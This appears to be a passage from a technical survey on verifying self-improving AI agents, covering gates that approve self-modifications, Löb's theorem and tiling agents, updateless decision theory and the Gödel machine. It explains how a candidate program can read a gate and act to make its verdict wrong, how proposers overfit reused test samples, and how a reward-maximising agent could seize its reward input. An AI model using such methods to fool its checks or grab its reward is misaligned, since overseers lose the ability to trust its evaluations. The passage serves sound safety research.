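Developers can make a randomized check more reliable by repeating it and taking the majority verdict. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that if the check already leaned clearly towards accepting or rejecting each answer, independent repetition doesn't change which answers it usually accepts. It only makes the opposite verdict less likely to occur by chance. Repeated calls to the same AI judge may not even do that, because their errors may not be independent.

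Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write the candidate in Theorem 1, but the candidate still exists, so the gate isn't both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues therefore describe secrecy as a defence against particular attackers. That defence also tends to weaken over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

A gate might instead store its earlier decisions and use them in later ones. But at any given moment the contents of its memory are fixed, which makes it an ordinary gate. Theorem 1 therefore gives a candidate that defeats it, though different memory contents may require a different candidate.

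The theorems cover only gates that are algorithms, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the theorems' not applying to people is no evidence that people judge correctly.

### What a time limit restores

The true score depends on whether a program *ever* outputs 1. We can replace it with the *bounded score* *J*_T(*p*), which is 1 if *p* outputs 1 on input 0 within *T* steps and 0 otherwise. Rice's theorem does not apply to this score, just as it does not apply to "halts on input 0 within a thousand steps", and anyone can compute the score by running *p* for *T* steps.

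A searcher also needs a limit *B* on the number of candidates it considers and a limit *T*_E on the steps the proposer may take to produce each one. Without the second limit, the searcher could wait forever for a candidate to arrive. It can then check everything:

```
search(p, proposer):
    for i = 0 to B - 1:
        run the proposer for up to T_E steps to get candidate q
        if q arrived and J_T(q) > J_T(p): return q
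    return "none"
```

This searcher always halts, since every step has a limit. Whatever it returns has a higher bounded score than *p*. If all *B* candidates arrive in time and at least one has a higher bounded score, it finds one. This is Theorem 3. Suppose there are 100 candidates, with limits of one minute to produce each one and one hour to test it. If the searcher tests the current program once and runs every step in sequence, it needs at most about 103 hours.

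The limits can vary between agents, depending on *p* and the proposer, as long as an algorithm can compute them before the search begins.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of turns, finitely many actions and observations, a time limit on each turn, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The expected reward is then a finite sum that an algorithm can compute exactly. With ten possible observations on each of 20 turns, the sum may have 10²⁰ terms. If the probabilities or rewards can be any computable real numbers, comparing two scores exactly may be undecidable, because no algorithm can always tell whether two such numbers are equal. A gate can still accept a candidate when approximate calculations show that it is better by some fixed margin.

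The self-referring candidate now runs out of time. Suppose that *q* runs the searcher to learn its verdict and that it finishes in *t* steps, where *t* is at most *T*. The searcher tests *q* by simulating it until it finishes, which takes at least *t* steps. So *q* has already used *t* steps before it can act on the verdict, and it needs at least one more, which contradicts the assumption that it finishes in *t*. It must therefore exceed the limit, so its bounded score is 0 and the searcher is right to pass over it. (If the searcher stops at an earlier candidate, it never tests *q*, but it has already found an improvement.)

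Even with a time limit on the candidates, a sound and complete gate must use more computation than they do. Suppose that candidates have an hour to complete the task but a gate decides in one second, perhaps by having a language model read the code. A candidate can then run the gate, act so that the verdict is wrong, and finish with most of the hour left. The proof of Theorem 1 therefore also applies to the bounded score, so no gate that is much faster than the time limit can be both sound and complete, even though the question is decidable.

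### Two accepted changes that make an agent worse

Theorem 3 guarantees that each accepted change raises the bounded score. Proposition 2 shows that the true score can fall every time.

Suppose an agent has four tasks, numbered 0 to 3, and the right answer to each is 1. The true score is the number of tasks it eventually answers correctly. The bounded score counts only correct answers that arrive within a minute. Consider three versions of the agent:

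| Version | Task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | right, slow | right, slow | right, slow | right, slow | 0 | 4 |
| *p*₁ | right, fast | right, slow | right, slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| *p*₂ | right, fast | right, fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

On a "fast" task the program outputs 1 immediately. On a "slow" task it waits for just over a minute and then outputs 1. On a "wrong" task it outputs 0. The change from *p*₀ to *p*₁ makes the program fast on task 0 but wrong on task 3, and the change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ makes it fast on task 1 but wrong on task 2. A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts both changes, which together halve the agent's true score. With 100 tasks, a similar sequence of 50 accepted changes raises the bounded score from 0 to 50 and lowers the true score from 100 to 50.

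None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, and nobody has to be trying to cheat. The proposition shows only that such a sequence is possible. But it isn't far-fetched, since developers who test an agent under a time limit push it to replace slow, careful methods with quick ones.

A test with a two-minute limit exposes the loss, because all the slow answers arrive in time and the three versions score 4, 3 and 2. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit in most rounds and a longer one occasionally. The longer test has the same weakness, since it would miss answers that took just over two minutes. It is not known how quickly the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

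A time limit can make a program look worse than it is, but never better. The original gate errs because it counts the current version's unfinished tasks as failures. A safer gate counts unfinished tasks as successes for the current version and as failures for the candidate, and accepts the candidate only if it still scores higher. This gate always halts and is sound for the *true* score. It rejects *p*₁, which scores 1 against a possible 4 for *p*₀, and it would reject *p*₂ as a replacement for *p*₁, because *p*₂ scores 2 against a possible 3. However, it may also reject real improvements. If the current agent runs forever on all four tasks, the gate gives it a possible 4 and never accepts a replacement.

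A measured score can mislead for reasons other than time limits. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose surroundings react to them, for example because opponents in a game adapt to a new strategy. It compares a test that needs little computation with a more demanding simulation of what happens after deployment. The 90 cases came from two small poker games and a set of multi-agent simulations. In 51 of them, none of the options that looked best in the test was among the best after deployment. In a separate experiment with one of the poker games, 2.5% of apparent improvements made the agent worse when opponents adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% when they adapted for eight. A longer time limit would not have corrected these errors, because the test measured performance in the wrong surroundings.

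### Does a real proposer know the gate?

The candidate in Theorem 1 contains a copy of the gate, or at least a way to find out its verdict. Moser and colleagues say a real proposer might get this information by querying the gate before submitting a candidate, learning from earlier acceptances and rejections, or reading a reviewer's comments. If developers block all of these, the proposer can no longer tailor candidates to the gate. Moser and colleagues regard blocking them all as a strong restriction, and it also deprives the proposer of information that could help it find real improvements.

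Things can go wrong without any such knowledge, as in the four-task example. In another example, from Wang and colleagues, a test ranks 100 programs perfectly except that it swaps two neighbours. The test is almost exactly right on average, but if the proposer always suggests replacing the better of these two programs with the worse one, it approves a bad change every time. So a gate's average accuracy over all programs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the changes it actually receives.

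Conversely, feedback from the gate is harmless if the gate checks everything that matters. Lu tested this with small programs that take eight true-or-false inputs. The gate ran each candidate on all 256 input combinations and, if it failed, reported one combination it got wrong. A proposer that used these reports needed about 10 calls to the gate on average to find a correct program, while one that ignored them needed 1,094. Both ended up with the same program, because the feedback only ruled out incorrect candidates.

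Most gates test a sample of cases instead, and the proposer may then fit its candidates to the sample. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, let a language model propose changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds of up to eight candidates, and the gate reused the same 2,000 examples throughout. A gate that always took the candidate with the largest measured gain accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs. On 50,000 examples that no gate had used, 75 of these changes were not improvements.

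Their own gate, REUSE, reveals to the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. It accepted about three changes per run, and all improved performance on the unused examples. It isn't clear how much of this success came from withholding the scores, since a simpler gate with a very strict threshold also accepted no false improvements. The experiment covered only one prediction task.

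### Must a gate accept every improvement?

Theorem 1 rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, though a gate that rejects every change is trivially sound and one that accepts every change is trivially complete. Neither of these gates is useful, so the important question is how many improvements a sound gate must reject.

The candidate in Theorem 1 is not much of a loss. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1 on every input, exactly like the program "print 1", which the gate is free to accept. In fact, a gate can do this for every improvement over "print 0". Let it accept only programs of this form, where `r` can be any program:

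```
q(n):
    if n = 0: return 1
    else: return r(n)
```

This gate only checks the program's text, so it always halts. It is sound because every program of this form outputs 1 on input 0. It rejects many good programs that have some other form, but using any of them as `r` gives a program that the gate accepts and that behaves exactly the same. Theorem 1 therefore limits which texts a gate can recognise as improvements, but for this score, a proposer that knows the required form can still get every good behaviour accepted.

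This doesn't work for every score. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on every input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. If a gate is sound and always halts, an algorithm can list the programs it accepts, all of which halt on every input. As with programs built from proved parts, we can then write another program that halts on every input but computes a function that none of the accepted programs computes. The gate therefore rejects every program that computes this function, though each would be an improvement. A gate that accepts only changes with a proof of improvement is also sound, but it misses infinitely many true improvements.

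In practice, missing some improvements may do little harm. REUSE accepted about a quarter as many changes as the gate that always took the largest measured gain, but accuracy on the unused examples rose by almost as much, 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. The simpler strict gate was too cautious. It accepted only 1.3 changes per run, and accuracy rose by just 2.35 points. When Sun and colleagues gave it 10,000 examples instead of 2,000, however, the gain was 6.90 points.

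Over an endless series of changes, caution could make an agent miss more improvements. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from features on which the two kinds overlap. To keep the total risk finite over infinitely many rounds, such a gate has to allow less and less risk in each round. Scrivens argues that if the risk allowed in round *n* falls like 1/*n*^*p* with *p* greater than 1, the chances of accepting a good change also add up to only a finite total. A gate that instead verifies safety, for instance by accepting only changes small enough to fall within a mathematical bound, can keep accepting good changes indefinitely at no risk.

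Developers can also accept an imperfect gate and prepare to undo its mistakes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) measured how often an AI judge was wrong about 80 recorded attempts at airline customer-service tasks. According to a trusted automatic check, 42 attempts had failed and 38 had succeeded. The judge passed 4 of the failures and rejected 8 of the successes. In a separate study of their own company's platform, Wang and Qi found that an AI judge meant to penalise unbalanced training data gave the same score whatever the balance in 9 of 37 configurations. No error message appeared, so such a gate can appear to work when it isn't checking anything.

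Wang and Qi propose that a change should go live without human approval only if developers have measured the gate's reliability, found it adequate, and kept the old version. In their experiments, restoring a stored copy of the agent's instructions brought back its earlier behaviour, but having a model reconstruct the old instructions did not. Even a stored copy can't reverse what happened while the changes were live, and in that time they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation.

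Developers also have to notice that a change was bad. In the four-task example, *p*₂ beats both earlier versions on every one-minute test, so developers who had kept *p*₀ would have no reason to restore it until they ran a longer test.

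## Why an agent cannot simply prove its successor trustworthy

A gate can avoid the errors of tests by accepting a change only when there is a proof that the change is good. Suppose the agent itself acts only when it has proved that an action serves its goal, and building a successor is one of the actions it considers. A theorem about formal proof that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the agent from proving that a successor with the same rule is as safe as the agent itself, even though the successor appears to be.

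### Proofs about proofs

A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so an algorithm can check it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and permit proof by induction. Because programs can be encoded as numbers, Peano arithmetic can express statements such as "program *p* halts on input *x*".

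Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 apply to any theory *T* that is consistent (it doesn't prove a contradiction), has axioms that an algorithm can list, and contains enough arithmetic to describe computations. By the first theorem, in the slightly stronger form Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, there are statements that *T* neither proves nor refutes. The undecidability of the halting problem implies a similar result. If *T* proved every true statement of the form "*p* never halts on *x*", an algorithm could confirm every case of non-halting by searching through *T*'s proofs, but no algorithm can confirm them all. So some program runs forever on some input without *T* being able to prove it.

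The second theorem is that *T*, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, meaning the statement that 0 = 1 has no *T*-proof. This is a statement of arithmetic because proofs are texts and can be encoded as numbers. For the same reason, "there is a *T*-proof of φ" is a statement of arithmetic, written □φ, where φ stands for a statement and not for the function that a program computes.

Löb's theorem is more general. If *T* proves □φ → φ, meaning "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then *T* already proves φ. The derivation needs three facts about □:

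- If *T* proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a finite computation.
- *T* proves that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, then so does ψ.
- *T* proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside *T*.

It also needs a statement *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "□*L* → φ", or informally, "if this statement has a proof, then φ". The technique that lets a program obtain its own text also produces statements like this. Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. It then proves each of these lines:

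```
1. L → (□L → φ)        half of the definition of L
2. □L → □(□L → φ)      line 1 has a proof, so the second fact applies
3. □L → (□□L → □φ)     the second fact again
4. □L → □φ             because □L → □□L
5. □L → φ              by the assumption □φ → φ
6. L                   the other half of the definition of L
7. □L                  because lines 1 to 6 prove L
8. φ                   from lines 5 and 7
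```

Gödel's second theorem follows if we let φ be "0 = 1". Because *T* refutes 0 = 1, the assumption □φ → φ is then equivalent to the claim that *T* is consistent, so if *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied proof-based agents in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky summarised and defended in the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent *tiling* if its decision rule approves building very similar agents, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

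In a simplified version of their model, let safe(*b*) be the statement that action *b*, if the agent or its successor performs it, meets the goal. The agent performs *b* only after it finds a *T*-proof of safe(*b*). If it finds none, it does nothing, which counts as harmless. Before building a successor with the same rule and the same theory, the agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code lets it perform *b* only if it has found a *T*-proof of safe(*b*). So if it performs *b*, then □safe(*b*).
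2. Whatever *T* proves is true, so □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*).
3. Therefore everything the successor does meets the goal, and building it is safe.

Line 1 is an ordinary fact about a program, which the agent can prove by inspecting the code. The argument fails at line 2. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*) only for actions *b* that it already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action its successor might take is safe.

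Requiring an agent to predict its successor's actions before trusting it would defeat much of the purpose of building a better successor, which is to find good actions that the agent could not. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* discusses how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. A programmer whose chess program plays better than she does faces a simpler version of this problem. She can't predict its moves, but she may have good reasons to expect it to win.

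Adding line 2 to *T* as an axiom for every statement φ makes the problem worse. The enlarged theory would have to include a guarantee that everything it proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every statement, including "poisoning the reservoir meets the goal". An agent using the theory could justify any action. The agent needs to trust proofs it hasn't seen, but no consistent theory can include such a guarantee about all its own proofs. This conflict is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

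A subtler repair fails for the same reason. It lets an action pass a test if the action is safe *or* if *T* proves that the action passes that same test. The hope is that any chain of such proofs must eventually end in a proof of safety. But for every action *b*, *T* can prove from the test's definition that "if *T* proves that *b* passes, then *b* passes." By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves that *b* passes, even if *b* is unsafe.

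### Two actions are enough

The Löbian obstacle differs from undecidability. Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must answer correctly for every program, so it no longer applies when a designer restricts the programs. The Löbian obstacle can arise for a single successor whose actions are all easy to check.

Suppose the successor can only open or close a valve. Closing it is safe, opening it floods a building, and *T* proves both facts. The successor will open the valve only if it finds a *T*-proof that opening is safe. To prove that the successor won't open the valve, the agent must show that *T* contains no such proof. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so showing that even one statement has no proof amounts to showing that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the agent can't do that within *T*.

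The successor is harmless if *T* is consistent, and its designers may have excellent reasons to believe that *T* is consistent. But the agent can't reach the same conclusion by the only kind of reasoning it accepts.

Limiting the successor's search makes the question finite. If the successor considers only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, the agent can in principle check them all and confirm that none permits opening the valve. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 texts of that length, too many to check in practice.

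Designers can also decide for themselves that *T* is trustworthy and have a frozen proof checker approve or reject each successor. The agent then never has to prove that *T* is sound, but it can't replace *T* or the checker with something better.

### Weaker theories and stranger ones

A stronger theory can justify trust in a weaker one without contradiction. Let *T*₁ be *T* together with the axioms "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for every φ. An agent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*. Adding the corresponding axioms for *T*₁ gives a theory *T*₂, in which an agent can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₁, and so on.

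But every generation then uses a weaker theory than the last. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, and the last one can't approve a successor of its own kind. Starting with a theory that combines all of *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on doesn't help, because the agent's first successor must use some particular *T*ₙ and has only *n* generations left. Logicians can build much taller infinite stacks of theories, but every descent through them also ends after finitely many steps.

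The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each height of hydra separately, but not for all heights at once. A theory that can also prove that Peano arithmetic's theorems are true can cover all heights, by showing that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each one and that those proofs are right. A successor limited to Peano arithmetic therefore couldn't prove something that its predecessor could.

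Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the theories never run out of strength. In one, each theory *T*ₙ says that whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Assuming that ZF is consistent, an agent can confirm this condition for any particular *n* by decoding *n* and checking it, so each agent in an endless line can trust the next. But the agent must not be able to prove the condition for all *n* at once. It could then convert its own proofs into proofs in the next theory and conclude that they were true, which by Löb's theorem would make its own theory inconsistent. *T*₀ proves that the condition fails for some *n*, so the agent believes that ZF is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians reject.

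The other construction adds an unspecified whole number κ to the language. Whenever κ is greater than 0, a proof of a statement about κ guarantees the same statement about κ − 1. If a successor proves that the goal will hold for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the goal will hold for κ − 1. The theory is consistent for every value of κ, so an outside observer can make κ as large as she likes. But the agent's conclusions depend on whether κ is positive, which it can't prove, and it isn't clear what κ would stand for in a real agent's reasoning.

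### The button that nobody presses

The strange beliefs in the set-theory construction are one case of a general problem. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that every infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound has a similar flaw.

The paradox concerns an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when, though pressing takes a little effort. Each day the agent can press the button or leave the job to the next day's successor, and it may do either only if it has proved that somebody will eventually press the button. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's successor will have proved this before it acts, and that whatever the successor proves is true. It concludes that somebody will press the button even if it waits, so it waits. Every successor reasons in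 the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has proved that somebody will.

According to the theorem, if each theory in an infinite series extending Peano arithmetic proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. These are structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a structure, "somebody presses the button on day *n*" can be true for an *n* that comes after every ordinary day. The ordinary whole numbers do not satisfy the axioms, so each theory contains a false statement about them. The theories may still be consistent, so consistency alone is not enough for an agent that has to get something done.

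A deadline removes the paradox in this example. If somebody must press the button within 100 days, the agent on day 100 has no successor to rely on and must press it. The difficulty remains for goals with no time limit, such as keeping a system safe indefinitely and repairing it "eventually" after each fault.

### Do agents that use probabilities escape?

One objection is that few agents wait for a proof before they act. An agent that acts when it is 99% sure needs to know only that its successor's conclusions are usually true, not that they all are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The derivation fails if we replace "has a proof" with "is at least 90% likely". When φ → ψ and φ each have a probability of 90%, the probability of ψ may be as low as 80%, so the second of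 the three facts about □ no longer holds.

Some commenters on the forum post had broader doubts. One argued that AI might be built on any of perhaps ten billion models that look equally plausible today, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. He thought researchers could wait until it was clearer what form advanced AI would take. Today's language-model agents lend this objection some support, since they don't search for proofs in Peano arithmetic before they act.

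Yudkowsky conceded in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the model is far from a realistic AI. He argued for proof because small risks accumulate. Suppose that statistical tests leave an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each self-modification. After a million self-modifications, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Proofs from the same axioms don't accumulate risk like this, because if the axioms are true, all the conclusions are too. He therefore wanted something like proof for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that interprets the agent's goals. He thought this was feasible because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment.

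The argument depends on the axioms correctly describing the chip and the goals, and a single false axiom could undermine every proof. The total statistical risk can also stay bounded if the gate becomes stricter each round, as in Scrivens's analysis.

Yudkowsky's other reply compares the model with chess. Somebody who can't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has little hope of building a practical player. On this view, researchers who can't describe a stable self-modifying agent in an idealised setting are unlikely to build one in the real world. He admits that the analogy may not hold.

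Avoiding Löb's theorem also does not show that an agent can trust its successor. Armstrong offered no positive result, and an agent that reasons about its own probabilities faces other paradoxes. One involves the statement *S*, "my probability for *S* is below one half". An agent that always knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself whatever probability it gave *S*.

Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that self-knowledge of this kind can be consistent if it is slightly imprecise. Under their *reflection principle*, whenever the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the agent is certain that it lies between them. If the probability of *S* were below one half, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of *S*. If it were above one half, the agent would be certain that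 *S* was false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly one half, and the agent can't tell on which side of one half it falls. The paper proves that a complete and coherent assignment of probabilities satisfying the principle exists. However, no algorithm can compute such an assignment, and agents that use one again face the procrastination paradox.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a way for an algorithm to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, revises these probabilities day by day. They act as prices at which traders can bet, and the inductor must set them so that no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

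This condition implies a form of *self-trust*. If the inductor assumes that it will give a statement a probability above 90% on some later day, then under that assumption its probability for the statement today is at least about 90%, with an error that approaches zero over time. This is a workable substitute for "whatever my successor proves is true", and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

The later self in this guarantee, though, is the same algorithm after more computation, not a redesigned successor. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. It can fail at any early date, when, as Demski and colleagues note, the inductor's beliefs can be almost anything.

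### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues look for positive results about agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them.

Some familiar decision rules fail this test. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, is about to flip a fair coin. On heads, Omega will ask the agent for $10. On tails, it will give the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a disposition to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates on this fact sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would replace its decision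 rule with one that pays.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, provided that the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two are equally good.

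They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is more realistic in this respect because it chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button on two occasions without remembering the first. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. Such an agent has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

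The main theorem about UDT 1.0 excludes these cases. It makes five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modification changes the response to one other observation only, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fairness.* Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and finding that the later self gives that response anyway.
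- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that its later self follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what that self will do.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the response its later self finds best is also part of the best combination of present action and later response.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* If the agent supposes only that the later response will belong to the best combination, it expects at least as much value as if it knew which response that was.

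Fairness implies that no self-modification is worth more than the best combination of an ordinary present action and a later response. The assumption of faith implies that the agent expects at least as much if it takes a suitable ordinary action and leaves the later response to whatever the best combination requires. The other assumptions imply that its later self will choose that response without interference. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

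Unlike the theorem about UDT 1.1, this result lets an agent trust decisions it can't foresee. Demski and colleagues still call the limits on self-modification severe, and they present their proofs as sketches. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They trace the remaining difficulties partly to *embedded agency*, in which an agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles such agents face, including the need to fit their models of the world inside that world.

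The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for a change, so the agent may still make changes to which it is indifferent. It protects bad goals as much as good ones. It also omits the usual reason for self-improvement, because the agent in the model evaluates its options without using time or computing power and so would gain nothing from a successor that thinks faster.

To model agents with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues want to combine UDT with logical induction. This is difficult because a UDT agent acts on the commitments that its earliest beliefs recommend, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues propose further conditions that they conjecture would give a more realistic theorem.

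A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption of faith. If the agent's estimate of the best combination falls short by at most ε, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε, because the error does not grow in the rest of the proof. For an agent that learns from its rewards, the paper argues that the average error tends to zero over many rounds. This argument still needs either assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a requirement that the agent keep exploring.

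An average can tend to zero even if the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in infinitely many rounds, as long as those rounds become rare enough. If a modification is permanent, one such round may be enough to end the guarantee. Learning from experience offers little protection because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an agent cannot observe the full consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

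## Rewriting only after a proof: the Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed an agent that may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth more than carrying on unchanged. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, revised the design until 2006. He first proposed it ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle.

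### How the machine works

The machine runs two programs in turn, which *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) calls the *solver* and the *searcher*. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The searcher looks for useful rewrites and for proofs that they are useful.

```
repeat:
    run the solver for a few steps
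    run the searcher for a few steps
    if the searcher has proved the target theorem for switchprog and time t₁,
       and t₁ is still in the future:
        wait until t₁, then run switchprog
```

Here `switchprog` is a program that the searcher has written. It can overwrite the solver, the searcher and this loop. The only things it cannot overwrite are a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

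What counts as useful depends on a utility function, which the designers supply. Schmidhuber's standard example is the total reward that the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

```
u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T) | s, Env ]
```

The machine's internal state *s* includes all its software, and *Env* is the state of its surroundings. The current time is *t*, the machine's life ends at time *T*, and *r*(*t*) is the numerical reward it receives at time *t*. E_μ is the expected value if the surroundings respond according to the probability distribution μ. This distribution may be unknown, but it must belong to a known set *M* of distributions. Designers can choose any other function that they can write formally, such as the worst-case reward.

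The *target theorem* compares two futures that differ in a single bit of memory, called `switchbit`:

```
u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))
```

If the bit is 1, control passes to `switchprog` at time *t*₁. If it is 0, the machine continues as before. The theorem must specify a time because the machine keeps changing while the searcher runs. A proof found after *t*₁ is useless, and the search continues.

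To prove such a statement, the searcher needs axioms about everything that affects the outcome:

- *Hardware:* how each instruction changes the machine's state.
- *Rewards:* which inputs count as reward and what each action costs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- *Environment:* whatever the designers know about how the world responds. This may be as little as "it follows some computable probability distribution".
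- *The machine's own code:* the initial contents of its memory, including the searcher.
- *The utility function*, together with ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

A program that stores a complete description of itself sounds circular, but Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text.

The searcher tries out *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through a few instructions, such as "add axiom number *n*" or "apply this rule to these two lines", so it can't insert an invalid step. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds as a time-stamped theorem, which lets the machine use its observations in proofs. The machine can also run a program and use the result, which is sometimes the quickest way to find out what the program does.

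Schmidhuber gives an easy example. The solver begins with an enormous set-up calculation, but in this world the way to earn reward is to press a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine would earn more reward if it stopped calculating and started pressing. The searcher finds the proof, and the machine replaces its solver.

### What "globally optimal" means

The Gödel machine accepts the first improvement it can prove, even though a better one could turn up later. Schmidhuber defends this choice with his *global optimality theorem*. If the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine runs a `switchprog` because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

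The proof is short. With `switchbit` at 0, the searcher keeps running and may later find and carry out other rewrites. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of any such rewrites. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and a trustworthy theory would not prove it.

Suppose that rewrite A is worth 101 and rewrite B is worth 1,000. If the searcher would find B tomorrow, continuing to search is worth nearly 1,000, so the machine can't prove that A is better unless A leads to B as well. But if the searcher would never find B, and continuing is worth only 100, the machine may adopt A, and this choice is globally optimal in the theorem's sense. "Optimal" here means better than whatever this searcher would otherwise have found, judged by this utility function and these axioms, rather than best among all possible programs.

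The theorem also assumes too little about the axioms, because consistent axioms can still be false. If one axiom wrongly states that pressing a lever yields a reward, the machine might prove that it should spend its life pressing the lever. The result can be worse if the axioms rule out something the machine observes. Its observations enter the proof as theorems, so the theory becomes inconsistent and proves every statement, including every target theorem. The machine could then approve any rewrite. Predictions with a probability below 1 can still be badly wrong, but Schmidhuber points out that they avoid such contradictions, because a surprising observation doesn't refute them.

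The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better when judged by the old one. This rule protects a bad function as well as a good one, and Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a badly chosen function will lead the machine towards a poor program. The standard example of a utility function is open to an objection. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that an agent that maximises the rewards it observes has a reason to obtain them without doing what people wanted. If seizing control of its reward input were provably the best plan, a Gödel machine with this function would carry it out, and the theorem would still apply.

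### Will it find anything?

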